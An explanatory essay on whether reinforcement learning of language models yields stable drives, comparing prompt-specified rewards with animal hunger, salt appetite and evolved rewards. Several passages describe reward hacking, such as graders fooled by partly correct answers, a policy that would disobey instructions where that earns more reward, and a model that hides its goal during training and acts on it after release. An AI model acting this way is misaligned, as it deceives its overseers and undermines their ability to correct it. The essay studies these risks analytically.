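# Fixed fitness and prompt-specified rewards: do language models acquire stable drives?

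## The argument that changing rewards prevent stable drives

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers apply it to large language models after pretraining, in which the model gains knowledge and fluency by learning to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Reinforcement learning then shifts the model toward answers that pass a test or please a judge, and it may leave the model with something like a motive. Animals have motives, such as hunger and thirst, that operate without anyone prompting them. One argument that language models acquire nothing comparable is that what earns them reward keeps changing. An animal's inborn rewards stay much the same throughout its life, while a language model in training gets a new task, and with it a new standard of success, at every prompt.

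### One episode of training

*SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for training coding models on long tasks, such as repairing software. An episode is one attempt at one task. The model starts with a prompt that describes the job and a copy of the software inside an isolated virtual machine. It writes some reasoning and some commands, the machine runs the commands, and the model receives their output as text and responds with more commands. After tens or hundreds of these steps, which sometimes take hours, the attempt ends and a grader, in this case a suite of tests, scores it. The score is 1 if the software passes and 0 otherwise, so hours of sound work that end in one bad patch score the same as no work.

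The score then changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each score with the average of the group. Suppose two attempts out of eight pass. The average is 0.25, and after division by the spread of the scores each success has an "advantage" of about +1.7 and each failure one of about −0.6. The weights then move according to

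$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $s$ for the prompt, $a$ for the response and $A$ for the advantage. The gradient term is the direction in which to move the weights to make that response more probable, so successes become more likely and failures less. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. An older method called REINFORCE, which *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) adopts, needs no group: it subtracts from each score a learned estimate of what the model usually gets on that prompt. The symbol $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, meaning the trained model considered as a rule that turns inputs into actions or text.

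Small changes to a model's weights can add up to a substantial improvement. Training of this sort with ordinary GRPO took one mid-sized model from 62.7 to 74.5 percent on a set of hard repository tasks, and Liu and colleagues reached 84.3 percent with their own variant. The training algorithm uses the reward score to change the weights, but the score need never appear in the text the model receives. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model nonetheless comes to choose its actions by what it believes the grader will reward, a disposition called reward-seeking.

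Graders differ a good deal. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practical handbook on this kind of training, contrasts a learned judge with a program. The learned judge came first for chatbots. As the RLHF Book lays out the recipe, developers train a model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them, and then train the language model against that reward model. The fitting works on pairs. For a prompt $s$ and two responses, the reward model $R$ must assign scores whose difference predicts which one people prefer:

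$$P(a_1 \text{ preferred to } a_0) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(s,a_1)-R(s,a_0))}}$$

When a reward model gives two responses equal scores, each has a predicted 50 percent chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 88 percent. The reward model only approximates human taste and has predictable gaps. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it "just a vibe check" and warned that a language model soon learns to game it (quoted in Willison, 2024).

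A program that runs tests or compares a final answer with the known one gives the same result for the same output every time, and flattery does not affect that result. But it checks only what its writers thought to check. A small experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) isolates this problem. Each prompt gives a rule for replacing digits with pairs of digits and six digits to convert, but the checker looks only at the last pair. A response with five wrong pairs and a correct last one therefore gets the same reward as a fully correct response. Scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the task is called reward hacking. It can also happen with real software because code can meet its functional requirements and still contain security flaws, according to the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026).

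### What the weights hold and what the prompt supplies

Liu and colleagues write the model's next message as a draw from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)$, and most of the dispute is about $\theta$ and $h_t$. The weights $\theta$, which training alters, are the same for every task. The context $h_t$ is the prompt plus whatever the model retains of the episode so far. It starts over with each new task, and a user who types a new request changes only this context.

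A model's weights ordinarily do not change after training ends. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) makes the same simplification, with one phase for training and another for use. Under these conditions, a conversation does not change the model. Notes that the model saves to a file can carry over to the next conversation, but only as text in its context. An aim that recurs across conversations, with nothing in the text to prompt it, must therefore come from the weights.

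Most behaviour depends on both the prompt and training. A prompt that asks a model to repair a program supplies that aim, but the model's readiness to adopt aims from prompts comes from training. A model fresh from pretraining might well continue a bug report with a second bug report. The weights must therefore contain some dispositions, and the argument concerns only a particular kind.

### What counts as a drive

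Here, a drive means a disposition to seek something. The disposition must persist over time, hold across situations, act without instruction, and resist interruption. Hunger meets all four criteria, and neuroscientists have studied its mechanisms in some detail.

In mice, AgRP neurons, a group of cells at the base of the brain, become active when the animal runs short of energy. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, used light to activate these neurons for an hour in well-fed mice without access to food. After they turned the light off and provided food, the mice ate nearly as much as mice that had fasted overnight. Waiting half an hour before providing the food weakened the effect only modestly. Every mouse showed the effect on the first trial, so it did not have to be learned. The treated mice would also work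 for food. When each pellet required more lever presses than the last, they pressed the food lever 223 times on average and a dummy lever 28 times.

The urge in that experiment lasted tens of minutes, but a drive is a disposition that lasts longer. A mouse is disposed to become hungry for as long as it lives, however often a meal quiets the urge. Thirst is also a drive, even though the urge to drink can fade quickly. When Chen and colleagues stimulated thirst neurons for an hour and stopped before offering water, the mice drank no more than usual.

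Kamath, Lodder and colleagues (2025), in *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling*, provide evidence on how broadly hunger affects behavior and how well it resists interruption. Their hungry mice spent longer than sated ones investigating an unfamiliar object that was not food, so hunger affects more than eating. In another test, the mice had to leave a shelter to collect drops of liquid food while a mock predator charged at them with noise and movement. Hungry mice kept collecting, while sated mice nearly stopped. This resistance has limits. In *Hypothalamic POMC Neurons Gate the Fear‐Feeding Trade‐Off*, a tone that mice had learned to associate with electric shocks suppressed feeding even after a day's fast. Resistance is a matter of degree, and the textbook chapter *General Principles of Motivation* (Macmillan) measures the strength of a drive by how much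 harder an animal will work, or how much more discomfort it will accept, to reach the goal.

The four marks are a working definition, and psychologists have used others. Noba's teaching module *Drive States* ties drives to specific benefits for the body, which would exclude language models by definition because they have no bodies. Clark Hull, an influential theorist of the 1940s, took drive to be a general energy that comes from need and powers behaviour of any kind. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 9 Summary* of a textbook on learning describes problems with that idea. Hunger selects behaviour suited to finding food, and it affects a learned action such as pressing a lever only if the animal has had a chance to learn what the food is worth when hungry. Acting without instruction is therefore compatible with a good deal of learning. The working definition also doesn't require feeling. If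 Anyone Builds It's *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, which played without any human-like passion for the game.

By this standard, a coding model that spends six hours on a bug and works around every obstacle has not yet shown a drive, because someone asked it to fix the bug. To show one, it would have to keep seeking the same thing under other prompts, without being asked, and when told to stop.

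### The argument and its rival

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Animals face one unchanging objective for life.
2. Language-model training rewards whatever each prompt specifies.
3. Stable drives form only where the rewarded objective is constant.
4. So such training leaves no stable drive.

Premise 2 has a compact mathematical form. Liu and colleagues write the reward as $R_x$, with a subscript for the task $x$, and training raises its average over all the tasks:

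$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R_x(\tau)]$$

Here $\tau$ is the complete attempt. Suppose one prompt asks for a function to be as short as possible and another asks for the same function with every step spelled out. A fixed preference for short code earns reward on the first and loses it on the second, so the two updates push the weights in opposite directions. A policy that takes the desired length from the prompt earns reward on both. According to the argument, over many thousands of tasks such opposing updates cancel out every fixed preference about outcomes, leaving only skill and the habit of taking the objective from the prompt.

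Prompt-specified rewards, whose criteria vary with the task, are no longer confined to mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. For other work, developers now give the grader a rubric, a list of criteria written for the particular prompt, as *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. The grader is then usually another language model.

The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 alone. Premise 1 serves as evidence for premise 3, because animals are the one clear case of stable drives, and their objective supposedly never changes. The word "objective" needs some care when applied to animals, since reproductive success and the taste of sugar are very different things. The conclusion also concerns only what reinforcement learning produces in a model. A model might still acquire goals in pretraining by imitating the goal-directed people who wrote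 the text, a possibility that Ngo and colleagues leave open.

Critics reply that the reward varies less than the notation $R_x$ implies. Each task has its own $R_x$, but finishing the task and getting a high score from the grader earn reward in all of them. Such aims are constant because they earn reward under nearly every training prompt. In the digit experiment, for example, the replacement rule changes from prompt to prompt, but the aim "get the last pair right" earns full reward under every rule.

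Ngo and colleagues argue that, other things equal, a policy is more likely to learn the goals that correlate more consistently with reward. They expect a wider range of tasks to break many accidental correlations, but not all of them, which partly supports the original argument. Acquiring resources, for example, helps with many real tasks. If human graders share a false belief, convincing answers get more reward than correct ones on every question the belief affects. The correlation need not be perfect, since a policy can learn a goal together with a few exceptions. Following instructions is itself a goal that a policy could learn this way. An early OpenAI model, InstructGPT, learned to follow instructions in English and then followed them in French, which Ngo and colleagues take as a sign that it had learned something general about obedience.

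Another argument for the same worry is based on the difficulty of training tasks. If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that natural selection favoured people who doggedly pursued a hot meal or a sharper axe because tenacity is useful, even when its goal is only loosely related to having descendants. The site argues that training on hard problems will make AI systems "driven" for the same reason.

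Premise 3 states that a constant objective is necessary for a drive, but does not establish that one is sufficient. Finding a constant aim across all the prompts would therefore remove the argument's obstacle to a drive, but supporters of the rival claim would still have to show that a drive forms.

Whether a model has stable drives affects how hard it is to correct. A system whose aims come only from its prompt, often called goal-agnostic, can be corrected by replacing the prompt, which removes the old aim. Such a system could still do harm, because a malicious instruction would redirect it just as easily. A drive in the weights would survive the new prompt and compete with it. Every copy of the model would have the same drive, and removing it would take further training, which might fail. Ngo and colleagues describe how a policy that detected it was in training could behave as its trainers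 wished, keep its goal, and act on it after release.

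## What is constant in an animal's life, and what is not

The argument's first premise is that animals face one unchanging objective for life. "Objective" here can mean an animal's reproductive success, the things it finds rewarding from birth, or the particular goals it learns from experience. A squirrel that visits the same bird table every morning had to learn about the table, but it did not have to learn to like fatty seeds. It likes them because squirrels with that taste left more young than squirrels without it. The squirrel will keep this taste for life, even though the table may be gone tomorrow. No squirrel ever experiences the difference in the number of young, which is a fact about many squirrels over many generations.

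An animal's learned goals change, so the premise has to rest on reproductive success or inborn rewards. Neither is constant in quite the way the argument requires.

### Fitness

In the simplest definition, an individual's fitness is the number of surviving offspring it leaves. Suppose a pale moth and a dark moth each lay 300 eggs in a place where soot has blackened the trees. If 1 percent of the pale moth's offspring survive to breed, its fitness is 3. Birds have more trouble finding dark moths there, so 1.33 percent of the dark moth's offspring survive and its fitness is 4. If the two kinds start out equally common, dark moths make up 88 percent of the population after seven generations. A biologist calculates these fitness values afterwards by counting survivors, and uses them to measure how strongly selection favours dark wings in that place. The moths themselves never receive these values.

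When English factories cut their smoke and the trees grew pale again, selection switched from favouring moths with dark wings to favouring those with light ones. Saying that it favoured fitness all along adds almost nothing, since any inherited trait that selection spreads has higher fitness by definition. On this view, fitness is a measure of the strength of selection, not its target. If a breeder keeps only the palest moths, for example, the target is paleness, and the fitness of the pale moths measures how strict the breeder is.

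Selection always favours the rule "do whatever leaves the most descendants", but no animal carries a rule that general. Some carry narrower ones. A species that lives through cold and warm periods is always under selection for "long fur in the cold, short fur otherwise", and some animals do grow a winter coat. Extending that rule to every circumstance would produce the general one, but working out what to do in each case would take a bigger brain than most animals can sustain, and errors would be harmful. Selection therefore leaves animals with simpler traits that did well enough in past conditions. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides made this point when they described organisms as executors of adaptations, meaning inherited traits that spread because they helped ancestors reproduce, and not as maximisers of fitness. Humans can work out what would maximise their fitness,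 but this makes little difference to what they do. For example, hardly any man tries to father hundreds of children through sperm banks, although he could do so with little effort or expense.

So fitness cannot be the constant reward in the argument, because an animal never receives it as a signal it could learn from. Evolution can still be compared more loosely to training, since it adjusts a population's genes much as training adjusts a model's weights. But this comparison is awkward for premise 3, which says that stable drives form only where the rewarded objective is constant. Selection favoured different traits in different times and places, yet animals still developed stable drives. A defender can answer that hunger and thirst formed because selection favoured eating and drinking nearly everywhere. That is a fair answer, but it brings the defender close to the critics, who say that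 an aim only has to be favoured under most conditions to become a drive.

### Rewards that depend on the state of the body

Inborn rewards are the better candidate for something constant. Animals do not have to learn to enjoy food when hungry or warmth when cold, and they enjoy both until they die. But how pleasant a thing is varies with the body's condition, an effect that the review *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* calls alliesthesia. Coolness is pleasant to an overheated animal, and even seawater tastes good to one that lacks sodium.

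Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this dependence into a mathematical model. They describe the body by a list of variables, such as blood sugar and temperature. Each variable $h_i$ has a set point $h_i^*$, the level that the body defends. Drive is the distance of the whole body from its set points:

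$$D(H_t)=\Big(\sum_i |h_i^*-h_{i,t}|^{\,n}\Big)^{1/m}$$

Drive in this sense goes up and down during the day. It is closer to a mouse's present urge to eat than to its lifelong disposition to become hungry. If the animal then eats or drinks something that changes its bodily variables by $K_t$, the reward is the amount by which drive falls:

$$r(H_t,K_t)=D(H_t)-D(H_t+K_t)$$

The exponents $n$ and $m$ control the shape of the function, and the model matches animal behaviour best when $n > m > 1$. Setting $n=4$ and $m=2$ keeps the arithmetic easy for an example in which an animal has only two variables, energy and water, and a meal always supplies two units of energy and no water.

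| State before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units short of energy | 9 | 1 | +8 |
| 1 unit short of energy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 unit over the energy set point | 1 | 9 | −8 |
| 3 units short of energy and 3 short of water | 12.7 | 9.1 | +3.7 |

The first three rows show the same animal eating three identical meals, one after another. The first is worth a lot, the second is worth nothing because it leaves the animal as far above the set point as it had been below, and the third is a punishment. In the last row, thirst cuts the value of a meal to a very hungry animal by more than half. If that animal first drinks two units of water, the meal's value rises again to 7.6. Keramati and Gutkin connect this effect with experiments in which one need reduces the appetite for something that serves another need, as when hunger suppresses sexual behaviour.

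Throughout the table the equation, the exponents and the set points stay the same, and only the bodily state changes. Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an animal which pursues these shifting rewards is in effect pursuing one steady end. Their proof requires that the animal discount the future, so that a reward one step later counts for only a fraction $\gamma$ of the same reward now. If time moves in discrete steps and $D_t$ is the drive at step $t$, the discounted rewards add up to

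$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,(D_t-D_{t+1})\;=\;D_0-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^{t-1}D_t$$

The starting drive $D_0$ is fixed, so the animal can increase the left side only by reducing the sum on the right, which means staying close to its set points. Without discounting, the rewards would add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, and a dangerous departure from the set points would not reduce the total as long as the animal eventually recovered.

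Animals can learn to defend a set point before their body departs from it. In an older experiment that Keramati and Gutkin use as a test case, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive signal. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves at the signal. Their response to the signal had changed considerably, but they were still defending the same temperature.

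An animal also has to estimate what a meal will do for it, because digestion takes time. In the model, it does this by taste and smell. This explains why thirsty animals started pecking a new key when water arrived in the mouth, but not when the same amount went through a tube into the stomach. It also explains why animals will work for saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories. To account for overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus for very palatable food that does not depend on need, and their simulated eater then settles above its set point. Inborn reward is therefore a proxy for bodily need, which is itself a proxy for reproduction, and either proxy can go wrong.

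Set points are only roughly constant. A fever, for example, raises the temperature that the body defends. In one rival theory, allostasis, the body shifts its set points in anticipation of coming demands. In another, there are no set points, and body weight is stable when opposing influences balance. Keramati and Gutkin reply to the second theory that a drive function can also describe this balance, with the balance point in place of the set point. This is mathematically correct, but a balance point can move when the food supply changes, so "fixed for life" is a simplification.

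### A cue that repelled rats and then attracted them

A laboratory rat has been hungry many times and may have learned from experience to value food when hungry. Salt allows a stricter test, because ordinary feed contains plenty of sodium and the rat has almost never run short of it. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) put rats into a sodium shortage, a bodily state that was new to them.

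Twelve rats had tubes that squirted liquid directly into their mouths. One liquid was a 9 percent salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. Rats will not usually drink it voluntarily. A metal lever emerged from the wall with its own sound to signal each squirt of salt solution. A second lever, on the opposite wall, signalled sugar water, and a third was followed by neither liquid. The rats soon learned to turn away when the salt lever appeared, and sometimes stayed pressed against the far wall. They went up to the sugar lever and nibbled it.

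After at least fifty pairings with each liquid, the researchers injected the rats overnight with drugs that mimic the body's signals of sodium deficiency. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The rats approached, grasped and nibbled the salt lever the first time it appeared, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Until then, the salt solution had always tasted disgusting to them. The sugar lever attracted them no more than before, and they still ignored the third. They got the salt itself again only afterwards, and they then showed forty times as many signs of pleasure, such as licking their paws, as on any previous day. Some days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the salt lever attracted them much less, although they had not tasted the strong solution in the meantime.

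Many models of reinforcement learning cannot produce this result, because they store a value for each cue and revise it only after new experience. Such a rat would have kept avoiding the lever until it tasted the salt again and found it good. Robinson and Berridge use an equation from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, in which the brain adjusts the stored value $r$ at the moment the cue appears:

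$$\tilde r = r + \log \kappa$$

The factor $\kappa$ reflects the current bodily state. It equals 1 in the state in which the animal learned, so its logarithm is 0 and the stored value does not change. If the salt lever has a stored value of −2 and sodium deficiency raises $\log\kappa$ to 5, the lever's value immediately becomes +3. For the equation to fit the data, $\kappa$ has to grow for the salt lever and stay the same for the sugar lever. The equation describes an appetite specific to salt but does not explain how the brain produces this specificity.

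Keramati and Gutkin define reward differently but reach a similar answer. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies their definition to sodium, so salt intake is rewarding while the body is below its set point and punishing once it reaches that point. The two approaches disagree about the alcohol experiment. Keramati and Gutkin object that multiplying or shifting a cue's value by the present bodily state cannot explain the result, since the animals' temperature was still normal when the cue came.

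The salt experiment used only twelve rats, and Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that practice with the sugar lever may have made the rats more easily attracted to any lever. In some earlier experiments, rats that had learned an action for obtaining salt did not perform it when they first became salt-deficient, and began only after tasting salt while deficient. The instant change may therefore apply more to how strongly a cue attracts an animal than to planned pursuit of a goal.

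Still, these rats had an appetite for salt before they ever needed it. Wild animals run short of sodium, and Robinson and Berridge cite reports of Kenyan elephants that follow volcanic smoke back to a mountain where they once chewed salty rock. The rats inherited a conditional rule, roughly "seek salt if sodium is low", from ancestors that needed it. The condition is false for most of a laboratory rat's life, and an observer who watched only during that time would conclude that the animal dislikes strong salt and always will.

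### Which rewards serve a fixed fitness

If fitness is not itself a reward, there must be some reason why evolution produced the rewards it did. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, approached this by simulation. They fix a measure of fitness $F$ and a range of environments, and then look for the reward function that leads a learning agent to the highest average fitness:

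$$r^* = \arg\max_r \; \mathbb{E}_{E}\,\big[F(h(r,E))\big]$$

Here $h(r,E)$ is the whole history of an agent that spends its life in environment $E$ learning only from reward $r$, without access to $F$. In the simulations, the best reward differed from the obvious choice of fitness itself, given whenever the agent earns some.

The first simulated world was a grid of 36 squares with walls, food in one corner and water in another. The corners varied from one lifetime to the next. An agent gained one point of fitness for each step on which it was not hungry, and eating relieved its hunger for just one step. Water earned no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and an agent that had drunk became thirsty again with a chance of one in ten at every step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best of them assigned these rewards:

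| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | +1.0 | +0.5 |

A hungry agent thus receives a penalty of 0.04 if it is also thirsty. Every reward function that outperformed the best one based on fitness alone included some penalty of this kind. An agent rewarded only for eating has to learn through lengthy trial and error that drinking makes the next meal possible, whereas a penalty for thirst gives it immediate feedback. But the size of the penalty mattered a great deal. When the reward for avoiding thirst was too large, agents stayed hydrated but did not eat often enough.

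In the second world, food was inside two boxes, and it escaped unless the agent opened a box and ate on the next step. In one version there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so the agent could not gain any fitness in that time. The best of 54,000 reward functions still penalised a hungry agent less for a half-open box than for a closed one. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening boxes, which would look like play or curiosity to an observer. When food appeared, they could exploit it immediately, whereas agents with a reward based on fitness had to start learning then.

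In both worlds, the best reward function captured what was the same in every lifetime, such as thirst preventing eating, and the agent learned what varied, such as which corner held the water. This result supports premise 1 better than fitness does, because it gives a reason for inborn rewards to stay the same while surroundings differ. But Singh and colleagues held the fitness measure fixed by design and searched through every candidate on a list, which natural selection does not do.

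*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) simulated agents that hunted for food, reproduced if they lived long enough, and passed on their reward functions, without an explicit search or a score to rank them. Starting from random values, the population evolved a positive reward for food, as expected, but the reward for movement was slightly negative in some agents and strongly positive in others. Evolution stopped when food was too plentiful. Selection can evidently fix one inborn reward and let another vary, so an animal's lasting taste for something does not prove that selection required that particular taste.

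Simulated agents can also have rewards that change across generations. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) simulated creatures that inherit reward values from their mothers, along with expectations of how much reward each will bring. They revise both through their own experience before passing them on. The population gave up a behaviour that was rewarding at first but harmful in the long run. Genes do not ordinarily record a parent's experience, so Bailey's mechanism is closer to upbringing or culture. Still, the simulation shows that a population can survive with changing rewards as well as with fixed ones.

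### Built in or left to learning

Singh and colleagues' division of roles between reward and learning has a counterpart in biology, in the question of when selection should give an animal an inborn preference and when it should leave the animal to learn. David Stephens, a behavioural ecologist at the University of Minnesota, argued that a common first answer, that learning is favoured when the environment changes, conflates different kinds of change.

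The idea fits into a small calculation. An animal must choose between two places to feed. Let $f$ be the proportion of generations in which the first place is the better one, and let $r$ be the probability that an individual's own experience points to whichever place is better at the time. An animal born with a preference for the first place is right with probability $f$, and one that follows its experience is right with probability $r$. Leaving aside the costs of learning, learning wins when

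$$r > f$$

Suppose an animal is born preferring one of two places. If that place is better in 90 percent of generations and experience correctly identifies the better place 70 percent of the time, the inborn preference does better than learning. If each place is equally likely to be better in any generation, learning is worthwhile even though experience is just as fallible. If experience is right only half the time, learning has no benefit, however much the environment changes. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, report that theorists agree that the predictability and timescale of change are crucial, although "change" is defined differently in different models.

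Aimee Dunlap tested the idea in Stephens's laboratory by breeding fruit flies for 30 generations under controlled patterns of change (Dunlap and Stephens, 2009, *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*; Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, her doctoral thesis). She varied how often the best choice stayed the same and how reliable the flies' experience was. Learning evolved under some combinations and unlearned preference under others, and predicting which would evolve required both quantities. The experiment provides direct evidence, whereas most earlier support for such theories came from comparing species whose evolutionary past nobody had observed.

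In a second experiment, Dunlap paired an unpleasant taste with particular smells or colours for 40 generations of flies, and varied how reliable each cue was. The flies came to learn better about whichever cue had been reliable for their ancestors. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review, describes similar biases in rats, which readily connect a taste with sickness and a light or sound with an electric shock, but have much more trouble with the opposite pairings. So even the goals an animal acquires in its own lifetime reflect what was dependable in the lives of its ancestors.

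The calculation also supports both sides of the larger dispute. When the right choice keeps changing and a reliable cue indicates it, selection favours animals that follow the cue, and supporters of the original argument expect a language model to follow its prompt in the same way. But selection builds in whatever improves fitness in every generation.

### What is left of the premise

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book behind the site If Anyone Builds It, would reply with their argument about tenacity, which holds that wants can persist without matching fitness. They argue that evolution could have given humans a single overriding drive for descendants, but a set of separate wants served well enough. They add that this works only until creatures become clever enough to satisfy their wants in new ways, as with birth control.

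Singh and colleagues' thirsty agents support the first part of this reply, since disliking thirst made them fitter even though avoiding it did not itself count toward fitness. But the dislike helped only within a narrow range, and an agent that pursued water too persistently went hungry. Thirst also mattered in every environment those agents could meet, just as food mattered to every human ancestor. The evidence from evolution therefore supports the claim that a drive need not resemble the standard that produced it, but gives much less support to the idea that a drive will appear when no one thing helps in every case.

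Premise 1 therefore holds only in a narrower form. An animal has a modest number of inborn rules that turn bodily states and outcomes into rewards. Those rules stay much the same for life, but the reward for any given outcome rises, falls and changes sign. This weakens the contrast with language models because, formally, Keramati and Gutkin's $r(H,K)$ and $R_x(\tau)$ are both fixed functions of a changing condition, which is the state of the body in the first and the task in the second.

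The conditions are very different, though, so the argument still has some force. An animal always has its body, which uses up energy on its own, so hunger returns several times a day whatever else is happening. The body regulates a limited number of variables, and nobody can give an animal a new set point through written instructions. A prompt comes from outside the model, can specify almost any standard of success, and is gone when the next task begins.

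## What stays the same when every prompt sets a new task

Premise 2 of the argument is that language-model training rewards whatever each prompt specifies. The notation $R_x$ suggests a separate reward for every task $x$, but researchers often write the prompt as an ordinary input instead. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), for example, training in effect maximises

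$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[R(x,y)]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training prompts, $y$ is the model's response, and $R(x,y)$ is +1 for a correct response and −1 for an incorrect one. Writing it this way doesn't change the training or the scores, but the same reward function now applies to every prompt.

### Many goals in one reward function

Researchers who trained agents in mazes and robot simulators had used this technique for years. A survey, *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), traces policies that take a goal as an input back to work by Leslie Kaelbling in 1993. In 2011 a system called Horde learned about many goals from a single stream of experience, using a separate value function, an estimate of future reward, for each goal. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal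 Value Function Approximators*, replaced these separate functions with one function $V(s,g)$ of the current state $s$ and the goal $g$. The simplest version joins the descriptions of the state and goal end to end into a single input. In a four-room maze, they trained the function only on goals in three rooms, and it could then guide an agent to goals in the fourth.

A toy problem in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) makes the equivalence easy to see. The state is a row of bits, each action flips one bit, and every episode has its own random target row. The reward is −1 while the row differs from the target. With four bits, the row 0100 is a success if the target is 0100, but every bit is wrong if the target is 1011. Appending the target to the row gives 0100 0100 in the first case and 0100 1011 in the second. A single rule then covers every episode: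 the reward is −1 unless the two halves match.

The same step works in general. The standard description of a reinforcement-learning problem, a Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward function. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (2015) defines a family of such problems, one for each context. *Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Dynamic Contexts* (2023) shows how, in the simplest case, the family collapses into one ordinary problem. If $x$ is the context, the new state is the pair $\bar s=(s,x)$ and the new reward is

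$$\bar r(\bar s,a)=r(s,a,x)$$

The best policy is the same under both descriptions. For a language model the context is the prompt, which the model reads anyway.

### Why the equivalence settles little

The reward in any training can be written as one fixed function of prompt and response. Suppose somebody wrote a thousand prompts and flipped a coin for each to decide whether long or short answers earn reward. The result would still be a fixed function, in effect a list with a thousand entries. A critic of the original argument might conclude from such a function that language models face a constant objective, just as animals do. But if the function counts as a constant objective, every possible training has one, and premise 3, that stable drives form only where the rewarded objective is constant, no longer excludes anything.

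A fixed reward function also does not determine what the policy learns to pursue. An agent rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game learned instead to run to the right, where the coin had been during training, even though its reward function never changed. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues more generally that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. For example, rewarding a robot for picking up rubbish strengthens its routines for recognising, approaching and putting away rubbish, but the robot need not come to value the reward itself.

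Policies are as easy to redescribe as rewards. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) define a motivation as a pattern in the model that favours actions it believes will lead to some result. They note that this definition fits any behaviour, since one can always say that the model "seeks" whatever action it takes in each situation. A claim about what a model pursues therefore has content only if it predicts what the model will do in new situations.

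### The grader has information that the prompt lacks

In the bit-flipping problem, the reward program uses the same goal that the policy reads. When an episode misses its target, Andrychowicz and colleagues store a second copy with the row of bits the agent reached as the target, so the agent can learn from the failure how to reach a different goal. Their agent solves the problem with up to 50 bits, compared with 13 without the extra copies. The method works only if the reward can be recomputed from the stated goal.

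Language-model training usually has no such guarantee. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) writes the usual reward as $R(y,y^*)$, where $y^*$ is a reference answer that the developers pair with the prompt. The grader has $y^*$ and the model does not. For software, hidden tests take the place of the reference answer. This also complicates the tidy equivalence, because *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) requires that what the policy observes fully determine the reward. If $z$ stands for whatever the grader has and the policy lacks, the best the policy can do is maximise an average over the possibilities:

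$$\bar R(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{z\mid x}\,[R(y,z)]$$

The instruction in the prompt is usually very good evidence about $z$, just as a sweet taste is usually good evidence of energy in food, but the grader assigns the score.

Suppose users ask for a function that raises an error when its input is empty, but in 30 percent of cases the hidden tests date from older code and require an empty list instead. A policy that always obeys passes 70 percent of the time, and one that always returns an empty list passes 30 percent, so training favours the first. But a policy that could tell from the surrounding code when the tests are out of date would pass every time, by disobeying only in those cases. As Mallen and Shlegeris put it, whenever disobeying can earn more reward, there is selection pressure against the motive the developers intended.

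Disagreements of this kind are common even in carefully prepared material. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of a popular software-repair benchmark. The audit covered 27.6 percent of the tasks, selected because models often failed them. At least 59.4 percent of the audited tasks, or at least 16 percent of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject working solutions.

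Benchmarks only measure models, but developers make training tasks from similar material. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes tens of thousands of repair tasks made from GitHub bug reports and their fixes. The developers kept a task only if the original fix made failing tests pass without breaking any that already passed. At least one answer therefore earns the reward, but another correct answer may still fail. Graders also make the opposite mistake, as when a checker that reads only the last two digits accepts five wrong answers.

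Premise 2 should therefore be corrected to say that training rewards what the grader scores highly, which the prompt describes with varying accuracy. Developers can narrow the gap between prompt and grader by repairing the grader. They can also rewrite the training instructions to ask for what the grader actually rewards, a technique called inoculation prompting.

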